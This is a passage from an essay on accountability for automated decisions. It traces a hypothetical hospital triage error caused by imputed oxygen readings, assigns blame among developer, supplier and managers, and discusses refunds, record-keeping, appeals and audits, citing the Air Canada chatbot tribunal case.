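Green's objection is strongest when people accept a system only because of a weak human check. If a hospital would use the system anyway, a nurse who catches a third of its serious errors is still better than nobody. The hospital should publish the share of planted errors that its nurses catch, rather than just say that a nurse reviews every case.

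### Tracing one error

Suppose a man of 58 arrives at an emergency department short of breath. His hands are cold, so the sensor on his finger gives no oxygen reading. The triage software fills in 97%, a normal value, and estimates his risk of serious illness at 4%. Because this is below the 10% threshold, it books him an appointment with his family doctor and sends him home. Nurses reviewed every such decision until two months earlier, but no one reviews this one. The next day the man is in intensive care with pneumonia.

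The hospital can look for the cause by running his case through the software again, with one change each time.

| Change | Estimated risk | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | Sent home |
| Previous version of the model | 5% | Sent home |
| Threshold lowered to 7% | 4% | Sent home |
| Oxygen reading of 90% | 13% | Seen urgently |
| No decision allowed without an oxygen reading | None | Nurse sees him |

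The results rule out the new model and the threshold as the cause, and suggest it was the missing reading. They do not prove that a reading would have saved him, because nobody knows what his oxygen level was when he arrived. But the last row shows that he would have seen a nurse if the software had not guessed.

The next step is to ask what each of those involved knew and could have changed.

| | What they knew | What they could have changed |
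|---|---|---|
| Developer | The software replaces missing readings with normal ones | The rule, or a warning on the screen |
| Data supplier, whose program passes on sensor readings | An update had replaced the message "sensor failed" with a blank | The update, or how clearly it told the hospital |
| Hospital leaders | Nobody had tested the software on local patients with missing readings | The decision to buy it, or the conditions for using it |
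| Manager who removed review | Nurses had changed only 30 of 6,000 decisions to send patients home | Which cases still went to a nurse |
| Clinician on duty | Nothing about this patient, who never appeared on her list | Almost nothing |

The manager's figure, that nurses had changed only one decision in 200, is not enough to justify ending the review, because the changes may be concentrated in one group of patients. Suppose 300 of the 6,000 patients lacked an oxygen reading, and 24 of the 30 changes concerned them. The nurses would then have changed 8% of the decisions for those patients and about 0.1% of the rest. Reviewing only those 300 would have preserved four-fifths of the corrections with a twentieth of the work.

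A manager who saw that breakdown and ignored it deserves much of the blame. If nobody produced it, the hospital's leaders deserve more, because they let a manager remove a safeguard without asking what it had been catching. The developer made a dangerous choice, and a sentence in the manual does little to excuse it, because the screen showed 97% as if someone had measured it. The supplier's share of the blame depends on whether it told the hospital about the update, because the software could have treated a failed sensor differently from a reading that a nurse had skipped.

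Blaming the clinician would make her a crumple zone, a person who takes the blame for an automated system's failure that she had little control over. This would not be so if the man had told her on his way out that he could hardly breathe, because she would then have had both the knowledge and the power to stop him.

This case does not leave the responsibility gap that Matthias describes. Nobody predicted what would happen to this man, but the developer, the supplier, the leaders and the manager each had part of the information needed to predict that it would happen to someone.

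The patient should not have to wait while the hospital, the developer and the supplier argue about their shares of the responsibility. He dealt only with the hospital, so the hospital should explain the error, treat him and arrange compensation, then try to recover money from the developer or the supplier. It should also, that same day, stop the software from filling in oxygen readings.

### Customers and suppliers

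An overcharged customer mainly needs the money back. The shop has the payment record and can refund the difference without a long inquiry into blame. But customers may not notice the error. Suppose a fault overcharges 20,000 customers by three euros each, and 1% complain. If the shop refunds only those who complain, it pays back 600 euros and keeps 59,400. The shop should find the other customers itself, especially since it keeps their money if it doesn't.

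A supplier is more likely to notice an error, because it has its own records. Suppose it delivers 100 cases to a shop whose system records 10, and the payment software withholds the money because the invoice does not match. A signed delivery note establishes what happened, and the contract usually determines what the shop owes. Speed matters most here, since a small supplier may be unable to pay its staff while it waits. It may also hesitate to complain about a large customer, so the shop should authorize someone to release a payment before the investigation ends.

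In both cases, blame matters less than it does for the patient, unless the company knew of the fault and left it in place.

### Keeping the records

The hospital could rerun the man's case only because it had kept the right records. A deployer needs to save, for each decision:

- the inputs as they arrived, and as the software used them after filling any gaps
- the version of the model and of any rules applied to its output
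- the threshold and the hard limits in force at the time
- the decision, any override and the reason for it
- who approved each change to the system, when, and on what evidence

If the hospital had saved only the inputs the software used, the record would show an oxygen level of 97%, and investigators would probably conclude that the sensor had worked. If a model keeps learning in use, the deployer also has to save a copy after every update so that old decisions can be rerun.

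The EU's AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, which may be too short for triage. A patient could find out a year later that the software missed their cancer. Keeping health records for longer puts privacy at risk, so the hospital should limit who can read them.

A deployer can also lose its defence when records are missing. Air Canada relied on its contract terms but did not give the Civil Resolution Tribunal a copy. It also offered no evidence of what the bereavement fare would have been, so Rivers accepted Moffatt's figure of 380 dollars each way. Moffatt had kept a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. A patient who types symptoms into a hospital's tablet has no such proof unless the hospital provides a copy.

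### Whether appeals and audits work

An appeal is useless to people who do not know that software made the decision. The notice of a decision should tell them this, list the main information the software used and explain how to object. The man with pneumonia might have objected at once if his notice had included the line "oxygen: not measured".

The objection then has to reach someone who can change the result. Three days after Moffatt sent the screenshot, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline did not refund the difference. The tribunal did not order it to pay until 15 months after Moffatt had first applied for the refund. Someone who cannot breathe cannot wait that long, so a triage system needs a nurse whom patients can reach within minutes.

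Green doubts that appeals protect many people, because they put the burden on someone who has already been harmed and may lack the time or knowledge to object, and because the person who hears the appeal may judge the software's output badly. A deployer can estimate what share of wrong decisions appeals correct by auditing a random sample. Suppose a service makes 100,000 decisions a year and reverses 60 of them after 200 appeals. If an audit of 2,000 random decisions finds 20 wrong, about 1,000 of the year's decisions were wrong, and appeals corrected only about 6% of those. Because the audit found so few errors, the true share corrected could be between about 4% and 10%.

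Audits and complaints find faults that automatic monitoring misses, as they did in many of the failures in *Evaluation Blindness*. But that study started from failures people already knew about, so it cannot show how many faults audits and complaints miss. Finding a fault also does not guarantee a remedy, since in some of the incidents that Wang and colleagues collected, nobody could undo the harm.

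An appeal normally corrects one person's result, even when the same fault has affected many others. Air Canada's representative said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot, but the tribunal's decision doesn't mention any search for other customers who had received the same advice. The textbook chapter describes a far worse case, in which British courts convicted hundreds of postmasters of theft or fraud over 20 years because of flawed software. A court that hears one such case may see only a dishonest postmaster, because the reason to suspect the software comes from comparing hundreds of cases.

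The hospital can search its records for every patient the software sent home after the review ended without an oxygen reading. If the software kept sending 2,000 patients home a month, 5% of them without a reading, there would be about 200 such patients in two months. If nurses would have changed 8% of those decisions, as they did before, about 16 people went home who should have seen someone first. The hospital does not know which 16, so it has to contact all 200, starting with the most recent because they may still be in danger.
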